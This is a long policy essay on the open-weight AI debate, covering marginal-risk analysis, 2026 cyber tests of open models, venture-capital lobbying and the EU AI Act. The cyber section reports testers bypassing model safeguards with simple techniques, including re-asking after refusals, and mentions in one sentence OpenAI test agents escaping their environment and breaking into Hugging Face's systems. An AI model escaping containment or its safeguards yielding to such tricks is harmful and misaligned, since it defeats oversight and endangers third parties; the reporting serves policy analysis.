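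Companies that sell chips, servers and cloud services gain when models are free, because customers can spend the savings on machines. Several of them joined the AI Alliance, which IBM and Meta launched on 5 December 2023 with more than 50 members and collaborators. These included the chip makers AMD and Intel, the server maker Dell, the cloud company Oracle, NASA and many universities. Maginative's *IBM and Meta Form The AI Alliance* noted that Nvidia, Amazon, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic were absent. If the motive had simply been to sell machines, Nvidia, which dominates AI chips, and Amazon, which leads in cloud services, would have joined too. The corporate members seem to have wanted, more narrowly, to catch up with the companies ahead of them, and Weiss (2023), in *IBM, Meta, and more than 50 others launch alliance*, presented the group as a challenge to the dominant firms.

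### The case for release and the case against

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues made the coalition's most careful case in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024). A foundation model is a large general-purpose model that others adapt to particular uses. At least nine of the 25 authors had signed Mozilla's letter, including Joelle Pineau, who worked at Meta.

Advocates argue that open weights let people other than the developer decide what a model may say. A hospital or a bank can adapt a model on its own machines without sending confidential records to anyone. Outsiders can check a developer's claims. If products use many different models, a single flaw is also less likely to break them all. Kapoor and colleagues qualify most of these benefits. They point out that researchers can't answer many scientific questions with the weights alone, without the training data, and that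 open developers improve their models more slowly because they don't see how people use them.

The leading case against release came a few months earlier from researchers around the Centre for the Governance of AI, a think tank within the AI safety movement. In *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) stress that release has no "undo" function. They argue that, besides removing the safeguards, someone with enough skill and computing power can train in dangerous abilities that the developer never tested for.

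Seger and colleagues also question the analogy with open-source software, where publication tends to help defenders because anyone who spots a bug can fix it. Researchers find flaws in AI models slowly and often don't know how to fix them. A developer who publishes a better version cannot make people switch to it, and criminals have good reason to keep the old one. Seger and colleagues therefore recommend releasing the riskiest models in stages, or giving access only to researchers and auditors, with governments ready to enforce this through licensing, fines or liability.

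The two papers agree more than the public quarrel suggests. Seger and colleagues wrote that open release had so far brought substantial net benefits and that the models of 2023 had arguably not reached the most dangerous level. Kapoor and colleagues accept that release is permanent and weakens safeguards. They disagree mainly about the burden of proof. Seger and colleagues want the developer to assess the danger before publishing, while Kapoor and colleagues want anyone who warns of a danger to show that open models add to it.

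### Marginal risk, step by step

Marginal risk is the harm a released model makes possible beyond what existing tools and information allow. A model that explains how a virus spreads adds little risk if Wikipedia explains it too. Kapoor and colleagues break assessing marginal risk into six steps, and one of their worked examples is an attacker who uses an open model to search software for security holes.

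1. *Identify the threat.* The attacker may be a lone hacker, a small group or a state, and automates the search for holes.
2. *Describe the existing risk.* Attackers need to find only one hole, while defenders must close them all. Attackers already have "fuzzers", which bombard a program with odd inputs until it breaks, and free attack kits.
3. *Describe the existing defences.* Defenders run the same tools on their own software first, pay outsiders to report bugs, and arrange their protections in layers so that one failure isn't fatal.
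4. *Look for evidence of added risk.* Kapoor and colleagues knew of no criminals who had succeeded in automating the search with an open model. Nor was it clear that a closed developer would catch them, because looking for security holes is also what honest engineers do.
5. *Ask how easily defenders can respond.* Language models improve fuzzers and help to explain captured malware, and defenders have better access to their own systems than attackers do.
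6. *State the assumptions.* Defenders will keep better access to the best tools and invest in using them, and stronger models will not dramatically tilt the balance towards attack.

Kapoor and colleagues concluded that the marginal risk was low. But when they applied the same method to fake sexual images of real people, they found a considerable marginal risk, because open image models had already caused documented harm and defence was hard. They also reviewed seven earlier studies of misuse and found that six had skipped or only partly completed some of the method's steps.

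They set aside scenarios in which an AI system escapes human control, and they acknowledge that their framework cannot handle dangers nobody has thought of. Both matter a great deal to the AI safety movement, so finding a low marginal risk of hacking does not answer the extinction statement.

*Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024), the proceedings of a meeting organised by Mozilla and Columbia University, took up the idea. The US Commerce Department also did so in the study that Biden's order had requested, which its telecommunications agency, the NTIA, published on 30 July 2024. In *Policy Approaches and Recommendations*, the NTIA considered restricting open weights, promoting them, or monitoring the evidence while preparing to act, and chose to monitor. It concluded that the government should not restrict open weights "at this time" but should keep the option of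 restricting some of them later.

NTIA (2024) cited the benefits of open weights for small companies, researchers, non-profits and individuals, but its main reason for supporting them was uncertainty about their effects. According to Nextgov's *NTIA advocates open AI model weights in report to White House* (2024), the agency held that even a perfect forecast of what models could do would leave their marginal risks and benefits "extremely difficult" to quantify. NTIA conceded that its study offered little insight into future models. It also admitted that the government could not yet monitor many of the risks or respond to them effectively, which makes its recommendation of monitoring harder to defend.

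### What the tests of 2026 changed

By late 2026 several entries in the hacking example needed revision, mainly because of one model. Z.ai, a Chinese company also known as Zhipu, launched GLM-5.3 in August and held back the weights for about two weeks while selected security firms tested it. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article in a newsletter that favours open models, the model scored 54.4% in Z.ai's own run of ExploitBench, a test of building working attacks on hardened software, up from 24.4% for its predecessor. Z.ai had rewarded the model for finding security flaws and had not intended to make it so much better at exploiting them.

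The 2026 tests mostly concern building and carrying out attacks, while Kapoor and colleagues had assessed the search for vulnerabilities. They had warned against lumping cyber threats together, so their narrow finding may have been correct for its time. But the change matters for their second step, because the old attack kits needed a skilled operator. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that GLM-5.3 can build a complete attack by itself.

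The fourth step also changes. Fasano and colleagues got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time with simple techniques that failed against protected versions of Claude. They work for Anthropic, which sells Claude and competes with Z.ai, so their comparison needs independent support. The AI Security Institute (AISI), the testing body that Britain announced at Bletchley, provides some. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, reported that safeguards on two earlier Chinese models had hardly hindered its testers. When one of the models refused a task, they asked again a few times.

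Other results are less alarming. In July, American and British government testers found that Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, did not achieve the most severe kind of attack in any of 41 tasks, while the best closed models, with their safeguards off, did so in an average of 20. The security firm Irregular later tested GLM-5.3 on 13 simulated multi-stage attacks. According to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026), the model completed three of them at least once, which was Irregular's highest result for an open model but still behind the leading closed ones.

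There is less evidence of actual harm. The House Homeland Security Committee and the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party (2026) cite public reports that whoever broke into several South Korean banks that autumn used a free Chinese hacking tool running on a DeepSeek model. The attacker may not have needed downloaded weights, because DeepSeek also sells access to models on its own servers. Closed developers have had accidents too. In the summer of 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems.

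Even so, a low estimate of marginal risk is hard to defend for the best open models of late 2026, at least in hacking. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026), Nathan Lambert, an advocate of open models, described a wave of critical security flaws that came to light in October as the moment when AI's cyber risks began to materialise. AISI cautions that its results concern only hacking, so they cannot settle the dispute about biological weapons.

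Judging a new model by how much danger it adds to existing open models also has a weakness that no test can remove, because each developer in turn can truthfully say that its model adds little while the total danger grows. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), which has three contributors who work for Z.ai, makes this point about successive releases. OpenAI used such a comparison in August 2025, when it released its first open-weight models since 2019. After deliberately training a copy for biological and cyber misuse, it argued that the models added little to what other open models already offered.

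### Resilience, and the time it takes

Some researchers would rather prepare for dangerous models than restrict them. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who had both worked on the marginal-risk paper, set out this position in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to change society over decades, as electricity did, because organisations adapt slowly. They oppose limits on who may hold powerful models because they think such limits are hard to enforce, concentrate power, and leave society badly exposed if they fail. They want to strengthen the likely targets of attacks instead, for example by fixing software flaws faster or improving filters for fraudulent email.

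Tse and colleagues accept much of this. They argue that whether a model is safe to release depends partly on how well society can withstand its misuse, and that open release can help by giving defenders strong tools. But they add the condition that defences must improve faster than open models do. They also conclude that a capability may be tolerable in a model kept on a company's servers but too dangerous to publish, and they recommend suspending release altogether above certain limits. Seger and colleagues argued for a similar position three years earlier, and it now comes in part from a company that publishes leading open models.

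How long defenders have to prepare depends on how far open models lag behind closed ones. AISI describes the lag as a preparation period, in which defenders can use the best closed systems before everyone has something similar. In 2026 Anthropic deliberately gave an early model, Mythos Preview, only to trusted defenders, who found more than 10,000 flaws in important software. Kapoor and colleagues had assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools, and in this case they did because a company kept its weights closed.

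Estimates of how far open models lag behind closed ones vary with the skill measured. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* uses an index from the research group Epoch AI, while Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) counts the days that open models took to reach earlier closed models' general scores. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) compares the two models on simulated attacks on computer networks.

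| Source | Open model | Skill | Lag behind closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | Hacking | 4–7 months, down from 6–10 in 2025 |
| Barry, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Hacking | 6–7 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | General | 93 days |
| Raschka, December 2026 | Amazon Ergo | General | 177 days |
| AISI, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Hacking | Matches a closed model of June 2026 |

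In hacking, defenders have had roughly half a year to prepare before open models match closed ones, and that gap has not clearly shrunk since the summer. A constant gap is less reassuring when closed models improve quickly, because the open models that follow six months later are far more dangerous than their predecessors. Security fixes can also help attackers. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Lee, 2026) found that GLM-5.3 could cheaply turn published fixes into working attacks before users had received the updates. Lambert is more hopeful, and took reports that emergency response teams were under strain in October as a sign that the system was working. Resilience may be the only option left for models that anyone can already download, but that does not justify publishing the next one before the defences are ready.

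### Does openness disperse power?

Critics on the left disputed the coalition's other main claim, that open weights reduce large firms' control of AI. In *Why 'open' AI systems are actually closed, and why this matters* (2024), David Gray Widder, Meredith Whittaker and Sarah Myers West argued that publishing weights does little to reduce that control. Building a leading model still takes data, labour and computing power on a scale that few can afford, and most people who adapt a free model rent their machines from the same few cloud companies. A large firm can also profit from outsiders' unpaid improvements and appeal to openness to resist regulation. West helped to lead the AI Now Institute with Amba Kak, who had signed Mozilla's letter, so there was disagreement within the coalition too.

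Meta's licence for Llama 2 illustrates the objection. It required any company with more than 700 million monthly users to ask Meta's permission, which in practice kept the model from Meta's largest competitors. Kapoor and colleagues, citing earlier work by Widder and colleagues, concede that open models are unlikely to reduce concentration in chips and cloud computing. They estimate that training the Llama 2 models would have cost about $6 million at early 2024 prices.

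Advocates reply that openness can still increase competition among the businesses that build on models. A company with its own copy of the weights can change its cloud provider, and no supplier can withdraw the copy or raise its price. But this freedom doesn't last long where models improve every few months, because the company soon wants the next version and must accept its terms. The House committees report that some Chinese developers have begun to require separate agreements from large commercial users.

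### Chinese models change the argument

The coalition of 2023 had assumed that the important open models would come from America and Europe. On 20 January 2025 the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek published R1, a model that anyone could use commercially and that performed about as well in mathematics and programming as OpenAI's best released model. A week later Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value in one day. *Red Lines* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, counts at least seven Chinese developers that now release capable open models.

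Both sides could use this as evidence. Advocates of open weights said that American restrictions would achieve little when anyone could download a Chinese model instead, and would leave the world building on Chinese technology. Their opponents could reply that a powerful model was now beyond the reach of any American regulator, as they had warned. The advocates' argument weakens the case for rules that bind only American publishers, but it doesn't show that open release is safe, and it wouldn't apply to an agreement that included China.

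Meanwhile, Meta was pulling back from open weights. In July 2025 Zuckerberg wrote that the company would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source", and in the spring of 2026 it withheld the weights of Muse Spark, its new leading model. Meta had supported openness because it suited the business, and could drop it for the same reason. The universities and Mozilla could not abandon openness so easily, and they had lost their richest partner.

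People worried about China then became the main advocates of American open models. The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) reports that a bill to promote these models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones advanced in Congress in September 2026. On 20 November the Republican chairmen of two House committees published the results of a seven-month investigation of Airbnb, the delivery company DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. They found that American firms choose Chinese models because the models are cheap, adaptable and nearly as good as the best. Smalley's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (2026) reports that the three companies used them for customer assistance, coding and taking inventory.

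The chairmen compare this to the spread of equipment from Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company, which Congress later set aside $5 billion to remove from American networks. They say that Chinese laboratories copied abilities from American models through fake accounts, and that the Chinese government wants foreign companies to become dependent. They also warn that users can strip the safeguards from Z.ai's model for a few thousand dollars, which is nearly the same argument the safety movement makes. Yet they don't conclude that open weights are a mistake. Their first group of recommendations is titled "Build the American Alternative", and they find that the United States lacks an open model that can compete on price and performance.

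Raschka's figures support them on performance. In December 2026, the best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was almost twice as far behind the leading closed models as the best Chinese open model was.

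## Why did venture investors organise, and were the rules a threat to start-ups?

By the end of 2023 the opposition had a manifesto, several open letters and a large online following, but few professional lobbyists. Start-ups were unlikely to hire them. A costly law might hurt thousands of young companies, but a ten-person firm that paid a lobbyist to fight it would bear the whole expense and share the benefit with all the others. A venture fund with stakes in hundreds of start-ups would receive much more of that benefit, so a lobbyist might be worth the money.

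Andreessen's firm, a16z, began lobbying in Washington in 2023, though not mainly about AI. ProPublica's *Lobbying by AH Capital Management, L.L.C. (d/b/a Andreessen Horowitz)* reproduces two of the firm's registrations, one covering only securities law and digital assets and a later one adding health care and AI legislation. So the firm already had a political operation, built largely around cryptocurrency, when AI rules became a serious prospect.

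### The "Little Tech" programme

On 5 July 2024 the firm's founders set out a doctrine for this operation in *The Little Tech Agenda* (Andreessen and Horowitz, 2024). They use "Little Tech" to mean technology start-ups rather than large established companies, and call bad government policy the greatest threat to them. Their argument is based on regulatory capture, in which companies turn rules to their own advantage. They say that every dominant firm was once a start-up, but that once it has won it tries to "pull the rope ladder up" by helping to write laws that newcomers can't afford to obey. They argue that competition then weakens and the economy stagnates.

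Andreessen's manifesto had already made this complaint, but the new essay also warned politicians that the firm would support those who backed Little Tech and oppose those who did not, regardless of their party or other views.

Only one of the essay's six complaints about the American government concerns AI. The others concern investigations of blockchain companies, pressure on banks to drop certain customers, procurement that favours big contractors, a proposed tax on unrealised capital gains, and regulators who stop large companies from buying start-ups. The last two affect investors at least as much as founders. Karpf (2024) attacked the essay within a week in *The “Little Tech Agenda” is Just Self-Serving Nonsense*, pointing out that most of the firm's political money so far had gone to a cryptocurrency campaign group.

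### Lobbyists and what they cost

A *Lobbying Report* (2026) that a16z filed in April lists six in-house lobbyists and their earlier government jobs. Collin McCune, who leads the team, directed staff on the House Financial Services Committee. Benjamin Napier was floor director for the Republican House majority leader, and Michael Reed advised the Democratic whip. The firm can reach both parties through people who recently worked for their leaders.

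Its spending has grown quickly. Axios' *2024 tech lobbying in review* (2025) gives the totals for 2023 and 2024, and *Spending money, lobbying, and cultivating relationships with Trump*, a Bloomberg investigation by Birnbaum and Seddiq (2026), gives the total for 2025. Revolving Door Project's *Marc Andreessen*, a critical profile that draws on public disclosures, adds the first quarter of 2026.

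| Period | a16z's federal lobbying | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $950,000 | Axios |
| 2024 | $1.7 million | Axios |
| 2025 | $3.53 million | Birnbaum and Seddiq |
| January–March 2026 | $660,000 | Revolving Door Project |

These sums cover all of the firm's lobbying. Its April report lists eight issue areas, three about digital assets and one devoted to AI, including open-source AI. The firm does not have to break down its spending by issue, so nobody outside it knows how much it spent lobbying on AI.

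Other venture firms spend far less on lobbying than a16z, but large technology companies spend more. In the first quarter of 2026, Meta spent $7.1 million, Amazon $4.4 million, Google $2.9 million, Anthropic $1.6 million and OpenAI $1 million, according to Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026). Yet Bloomberg Law's *Andreessen Horowitz’s Rising Influence Over Trump-Era AI Policy* (2026) reports that a16z had become "the first outside call" for senior White House officials and Republican aides considering AI policy. Such access evidently depends on more than lobbying budgets. The founders were also major campaign donors, and individuals at the firm gave $50 million to a single AI-related political group, according to Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker*.

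The firm also lobbied in the states. The Revolving Door Project found that the firm paid one consultancy $129,750 in 2023 and 2024 to oppose California's safety bill, SB 1047, and $360,000 since 2025 to work on later bills there. It paid a New York consultancy $50,000 to lobby on the RAISE Act, a bill with similar aims.

### Y Combinator and the American Innovators Network

Garry Tan's Y Combinator took a different route into politics by hiring Luther Lowe in October 2023. Lowe had spent years at the review site Yelp accusing Google of being a monopoly, according to Axios' *Y Combinator hires Yelp veteran to lead public policy* (2023). His job was to speak for start-ups in general, and soon included the campaign against SB 1047. In June 2024, Y Combinator wrote an open letter against the bill that more than 140 companies signed, according to ITPro's *Lawmakers and startups lock horns over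 California AI legislation*.

The two investors launched the American Innovators Network together on 2 April 2025. It described itself as the first group to focus solely on small technology start-ups. Its other founding partners were Anyscale, which makes software for running AI programs on many machines, Sourcegraph, which makes coding tools, and Exowatt, an energy company. The first director, Vanessa Day, came from Targeted Victory, a Republican consultancy, according to Axios' *Little Tech launches new policy coalition* (2025). Birnbaum and Seddiq report that the group spent more than $350,000 opposing AI safety legislation in New York alone.

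By April 2026 the American Innovators Network (2026) had more than 30 partners. Most are small companies in fields such as health care, design and security, but a16z appears twice on the list, once under its own name and once as Speedrun, its programme for new start-ups. The list also includes Scale AI, in which Meta had bought a 49% stake, and Applied Intuition, a maker of software for self-driving vehicles whose board includes Andreessen. The list does not show how many of the small companies would have organised without their investors.

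In 2026, two political operations that a16z funds took opposite sides on SB 315, an Illinois bill resembling the RAISE Act. The network criticised the bill, while Build American AI, which is part of the other operation, supported it. Revolving Door Project cites a journalist who thought the firm was hedging its bets.

### The fixed-cost argument

The investors' main economic claim is that compliance is largely a fixed cost. A company must hire a lawyer, write a safety plan and pay an auditor whether it has a hundred customers or a hundred million. Large companies can spread the expense over more revenue, so a rule that burdens every company may still help them by burdening smaller rivals more.

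Suppose a law costs every AI developer $1 million a year. A company with revenue of $5 million would lose 20% of it, or perhaps the salaries of five engineers, while a company with revenue of $5 billion would lose 0.02%. Even if the larger company had ten times as much paperwork and paid $10 million, it would lose only 0.2%.

Now suppose the law exempts any model that costs less than $100 million to train. The small company would need twenty years' revenue to train a model above that threshold, so it almost certainly owes nothing. The large company still owes its $1 million, so the law now slightly favours the small one. But some start-ups can afford to train models above the threshold with investors' money. The third company in this invented example has hardly any sales but has raised $1 billion.

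| Invented company | Revenue | Cost of largest model | Annual compliance cost without the exemption | With the exemption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small developer | $5 million | $1 million | $1 million (20% of revenue) | Nothing |
| Large developer | $5 billion | $1 billion | $1 million (0.02% of revenue) | $1 million (0.02% of revenue) |
| Well-funded newcomer | $5 million | $150 million | $1 million (20% of revenue) | $1 million (20% of revenue) |

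A company that has raised $1 billion doesn't pay its bills out of revenue, so the newcomer's 20% overstates the burden. The same $1 million is less than 1% of what it spent on its model. With the exemption, the direct cost falls only on companies that can spend $100 million on a single model, and it is small compared with that sum.

The opponents of SB 1047 and the RAISE Act often argued as though no such exemption existed, although sponsors had aimed both bills at large developers. American Innovators Network's *Protect New York’s Tech Economy* said that rules like the RAISE Act "impose crushing costs on startups". a16z's *The Precautionary Empire* compared the act to Dodd-Frank, the banking law Congress passed after the 2008 financial crisis, and noted that more than a thousand small banks had since disappeared. But the number of American banks had been falling since the 1980s, so the law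 can't account for the whole loss.

The larger companies' behaviour is also evidence against the idea that these rules would protect them. Sam Altman, who had asked the Senate for licensing in 2023, joined the critics of SB 1047 in 2024, and OpenAI lobbied alongside a16z on the RAISE Act. If the bills had offered OpenAI an easy way to shut out competitors, it would probably have welcomed them, although a company may misjudge its interests or object to one bill while wanting another.

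### Do exemptions work?

Appenzeller and Perault (2025), in *To Help AI Startups Compete, Use Revenue-based Thresholds*, give a16z's most detailed answer to the objection about exemptions. They accept that legislators usually mean to spare start-ups but think thresholds based on computing power or training cost will fail to do so.

Thresholds based on computing power certainly become outdated. The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the figure in Biden's order. As chips improve, smaller companies will be able to exceed both thresholds. Appenzeller and Perault's main example is a 2023 proposal by the campaign group PauseAI to require government approval for models with more than one billion parameters. By 2025, that rule would have covered almost every serious developer. The example is extreme, because OpenAI's GPT-2 had already passed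 one billion parameters in 2019.

A threshold set in dollars has the opposite effect. As computing gets cheaper, a model that once cost $100 million may cost $20 million, and the law no longer covers its developer. This should worry safety campaigners more than start-ups, because the cheaper model is just as capable. The threshold would hurt start-ups only if competition forced them to keep increasing their total spending, which is possible, but such start-ups would be very well funded.

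It is hard to decide which spending should count towards a dollar threshold. Many start-ups adapt someone else's model instead of training one from scratch. Appenzeller and Perault ask what a model costs if one developer spends $40 million on the initial training and another spends $10 million refining it. They also describe a small model that DeepSeek made by training a Meta model on examples from DeepSeek's own larger model. The final step probably cost less than $1,000, but all the research behind the two companies' models might come to $1 billion. A start-up can't be sure it is exempt unless it knows which figure counts under the law.

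This is a good argument for careful drafting. A legislature could settle this by counting only what each company spends on its own training runs. The $40 million example would fall below a $100 million threshold even if the law added both sums together. Appenzeller and Perault also estimate that up to 90% of development costs come before the final run, in experiments and failed attempts. If a law counted those too, a company might reach the threshold with a final run that cost only $10 million.

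The investors would prefer the rules to apply above a revenue threshold, because a company with large sales can pay for lawyers. That protects start-ups well, but it ignores the reason for the rules, which is the safety movement's worry about what a model can do. A laboratory with no sales can train a dangerous model. a16z's *What counts as an AI startup* concedes that revenue is an imperfect guide even to a company's size, since one company with few employees reached annualised sales of $500 million after about 15 months.

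a16z may have defined "small" developers very broadly. Alex Bores, a sponsor of the RAISE Act, told Bloomberg that he had asked the firm's policy team how to define small, medium and large developers. He said they suggested that a small developer was one with up to $50 billion a year in revenue from AI products, which he thought would exempt practically every company in the world. This is an opponent's account of a private exchange. If it is accurate, the definition would have exempted OpenAI and Anthropic as well as start-ups, and a16z was asking for almost no regulation.

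### Costs that reach start-ups indirectly

An exempt start-up may still pay for a law indirectly, because most young AI companies buy access to a large developer's model, and the developer can raise its prices to cover compliance. The effect is probably small. If compliance cost the large company in the worked example $50 million a year instead of $1 million, and it passed the full cost on to customers, its prices would rise by 1%. A start-up that spends $500,000 a year on access would pay $5,000 more.

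Losing access to a model altogether would be much worse for start-ups. IBM and Meta's AI Alliance told New York legislators that the RAISE Act would make developers liable for later uses of their models that they could not control. It said developers would then stop releasing advanced open models in the state, which would hurt start-ups that depended on them even though the law did not apply to those start-ups. This is the investors' best remaining argument, because exempting small companies would not prevent the harm. Its strength depends on the wording of each bill and on whether developers would really withhold their models. By 2026 the best open models were Chinese, which also limits how much of the supply an American state could cut off.

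Investors also complain about having to follow different laws in fifty states. When New York's governor signed a narrower RAISE Act in December 2025, American Innovators Network's *AIN Statement on RAISE Act* welcomed the changes for small companies but said the law added to a "growing patchwork" for small developers. A start-up that is exempt from such laws in every state has little to do beyond confirming that it is exempt. But states also regulate what AI products do, such as screening job applicants or talking to children, and a company with ten employees may well sell such a product.

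Perault, who leads a16z's work on AI policy, said in The Cognitive Revolution's *a16z on Protecting Little Tech* that the firm wants governments to regulate harmful uses of AI rather than its development. But most start-ups build applications, so rules on use would affect far more of them than rules on training the largest models. The firm has also opposed some rules on use. In California it lobbied against AB 1018, on automated decisions, and AB 1064, on children's use of AI. The firm could support the principle and still object to these bills, but its idea of regulating use seems to rely heavily on punishing people who misuse AI, which would place few obligations on the companies that sell it.

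### What the investors own

In *Accelerating the American Scientific Enterprise*, a December 2025 submission to the government, a16z disclosed that its funds hold investments in numerous AI developers. Revolving Door Project counts more than 142 AI companies among the firm's investments, including OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI. The firm also backed Mistral and two newer laboratories, Safe Superintelligence and Thinking Machines Lab, which raised billions of dollars while they had little or nothing to sell. Andreessen sits on Meta's board. Birnbaum and Seddiq report that a16z managed $90 billion in January 2026 and had invested in 10 of the world's 15 most valuable venture-backed private companies.

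Y Combinator's stake in OpenAI is harder to establish. Willison (2026) quotes the technology writer John Gruber, who put it at about 0.6%, citing an unnamed person who knew several OpenAI investors. At OpenAI's valuation of $852 billion that spring, the stake would be worth more than $5 billion.

Both investors own shares in many more small companies than large ones, so these holdings do not disprove their claim to speak for small firms. The holdings do make "Little Tech" a misleading name for what the investors stand to gain. Venture funds earn most of their money from the few companies that become enormous and from start-ups sold to large buyers. A founder who wants protection from Google and an investor who hopes Google will buy the company want different things from competition law. The *Agenda* supports the investor's position when it objects to blocked takeovers, and Birnbaum and Seddiq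 found that a16z had not lobbied for antitrust action against the largest technology companies.

The firm has also campaigned openly with those companies. Four months after the *Agenda*, the firm's founders signed a joint statement, *AI for Startups*, with Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and its president, Brad Smith. Horowitz, Smith and colleagues (2024) said that governments should regulate AI only where the benefits outweigh the costs, including the cost of bureaucracy to start-ups. Microsoft was then OpenAI's largest investor. In 2025 a16z and the American Innovators Network both backed Senator Ted Cruz's framework for light federal regulation. The Senate Commerce Committee's *List of Supporting Organizations of Sen. Cruz’s AI Framework* has 25 names, including Meta, Microsoft, the US Chamber of Commerce and the accelerationist Alliance for the Future.

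Vertesi, boyd and colleagues (2026), in *Reckoning with the Political Economy of AI*, point out that dominant firms can protect themselves by getting governments to remove rules, as well as by getting them to impose rules that newcomers can't afford. The theory of regulatory capture in the *Agenda* leaves out the first possibility. A company's opposition to regulation doesn't by itself show whether it is a challenger or a dominant firm.

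### Conviction as well as interest

There is good evidence that the investors believe what they say. Andreessen was complaining about stagnation before the bills his firm fought existed. The firm, a16z, has also taken a harder line than some of the largest companies. Birnbaum and Seddiq report that Microsoft and Amazon were willing to compromise on federal standards, while a16z rejected any significant new rules on developing AI. Its chief legal officer, Jai Ramaswamy, explained that large companies can afford such compromises because they have lawyers and compliance budgets that small companies lack. This is the fixed-cost argument again, but a16z is also an investor in OpenAI, so refusing to compromise would suit its interests even if the refusal is sincere.

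Y Combinator has a stronger claim to independence, because it asks the government to act against large companies. The day before the American Innovators Network began, Tan (2025) told a Senate committee that "unchecked concentration of power in big tech" had limited innovation, and asked for start-ups to get open access to the big platforms. Gazetteer SF's *Mr. Tan goes to Washington* reports that Tan accused Apple of using its control of the voice assistant Siri to keep customers from better AI. Rules requiring open access would help Y Combinator's companies, including OpenAI, but they would also impose real duties on some of the industry's most powerful firms, and a16z has shown little interest in such rules.

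Start-up founders have voiced the same fears. According to Axios (2026), guests at a New York discussion in June 2026 warned that badly designed rules would let the largest companies dominate the industry. The American Innovators Network sponsored the event, so these warnings are weak evidence of what founders think independently of their investors.

John O'Farrell, the first general partner a16z hired, has reached a harsher view. In June 2026 he published an essay in the New York Times titled *We Can’t Let My Former V.C. Colleagues Buy Off Our Democracy*. After decades in start-ups, he still believed that upstarts should be able to win on their merits, but he wrote that the threat to this ideal now came "from inside Silicon Valley", led in part by his friends and former partners.

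## How did start-up and open-source arguments change the EU AI Act?

Start-ups used these arguments to try to change the EU's AI Act before investors used them to oppose American bills. The Act is a good case to study because each stage of its negotiation left a written position to compare with the final law.

The European Commission proposes EU laws, which the elected European Parliament and the Council of national ministers then amend and must agree on. The Commission's 2021 proposal regulated AI mainly by its uses. Software that ranks job applicants would count as "high-risk" and face strict rules, while a spam filter would face almost none. ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in late 2022, fitted this scheme badly because the model behind it had no single use.

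### What Parliament wanted in June 2023

On 14 June 2023 the European Parliament adopted amendments that included a new Article 28b on foundation models. Before putting such a model on the market, its developer would have had to identify and reduce foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment and democracy. The developer would also have had to test the model with help from independent experts, check the training data for bias, register the model in an EU database and keep its technical documentation for ten years.

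Article 28b had no size threshold and expressly covered models under free and open-source licences, so a volunteer group that published a small language model would have had the same basic duties as OpenAI. The fixed-cost argument was therefore a serious objection to Article 28b, though it is weak against American bills that exempt cheaper models.

Open-source developers had already won a concession from the European Parliament, though. According to *Artificial Intelligence Act*, Parliament's official summary of the vote, members added exemptions for research and for AI components under open-source licences. The amendments passed by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions. Anyone who wanted to remove the rules for foundation models now had to persuade the governments in the Council.

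### The November intervention

Social Europe's *Big Tech lobbying is derailing the AI Act* reports that Mistral opened a lobbying office in Brussels in the summer of 2023 and put Cédric O in charge of EU relations. He had been France's secretary of state for digital affairs and was close to President Emmanuel Macron. He argued that the act could kill Mistral. Mistral and Aleph Alpha, a German developer of language models, both lobbied their own governments.

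O also helped start an open letter, signed by 150 European companies, against the act. The other initiators were the chairman of Airbus and a founding partner of the venture fund La Famiglia, according to Corporate Europe Observatory (2024), a group that monitors lobbying in Brussels. So in Europe, too, start-ups, investors and a large established company campaigned together.

In November, France, Germany and Italy circulated a joint paper that opposed any statutory regulation of foundation models and proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct" instead, according to Table.Media's *AI Act* (2023). Developers would publish data sheets describing each model, its intended uses and the results of bias studies, according to Agence Europe's *France, Germany and Italy unite to oppose rules on foundation models*. Euractiv's *France, Germany, Italy push for ‘mandatory self-regulation’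 for foundation models* (2023) reports that there would be no sanctions at first.

The paper's argument of principle, quoted by TechInformed, was that the risks lie "in the application of AI systems rather than in the technology itself". On this view, the danger of a model, like that of a programming language, depends on what people build with it.

The paper was a serious threat because France, Germany and Italy needed only one more country to block the act. Under the Council's voting rules, blocking a law takes at least four countries with more than 35% of the EU's population, and these three have almost half. Late that month, AI experts wrote to the German government that dropping foundation models from the act would make it a historic failure. The negotiators reached a deal on 9 December.

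### What the final act requires

The final act places legal duties on developers of all general-purpose models, the term that replaced "foundation models", and heavier ones on developers of the most powerful. The basic duties, set out on the European Commission's *Article 53* page, are to write technical documentation for the authorities, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of the training data.

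An open-source developer is exempt from the first two duties but not the other two. To qualify, the developer must publish the model's weights and information about its architecture and use, under a licence that lets people access, use, modify and distribute the model. *Comparative Global AI Regulation* (2024) explains that posting a model on a public site does not in itself count as making money from it. The licence test is stricter than the everyday meaning of "open source". Meta's licence for Llama 2 would probably fail it because it made very large companies ask permission.

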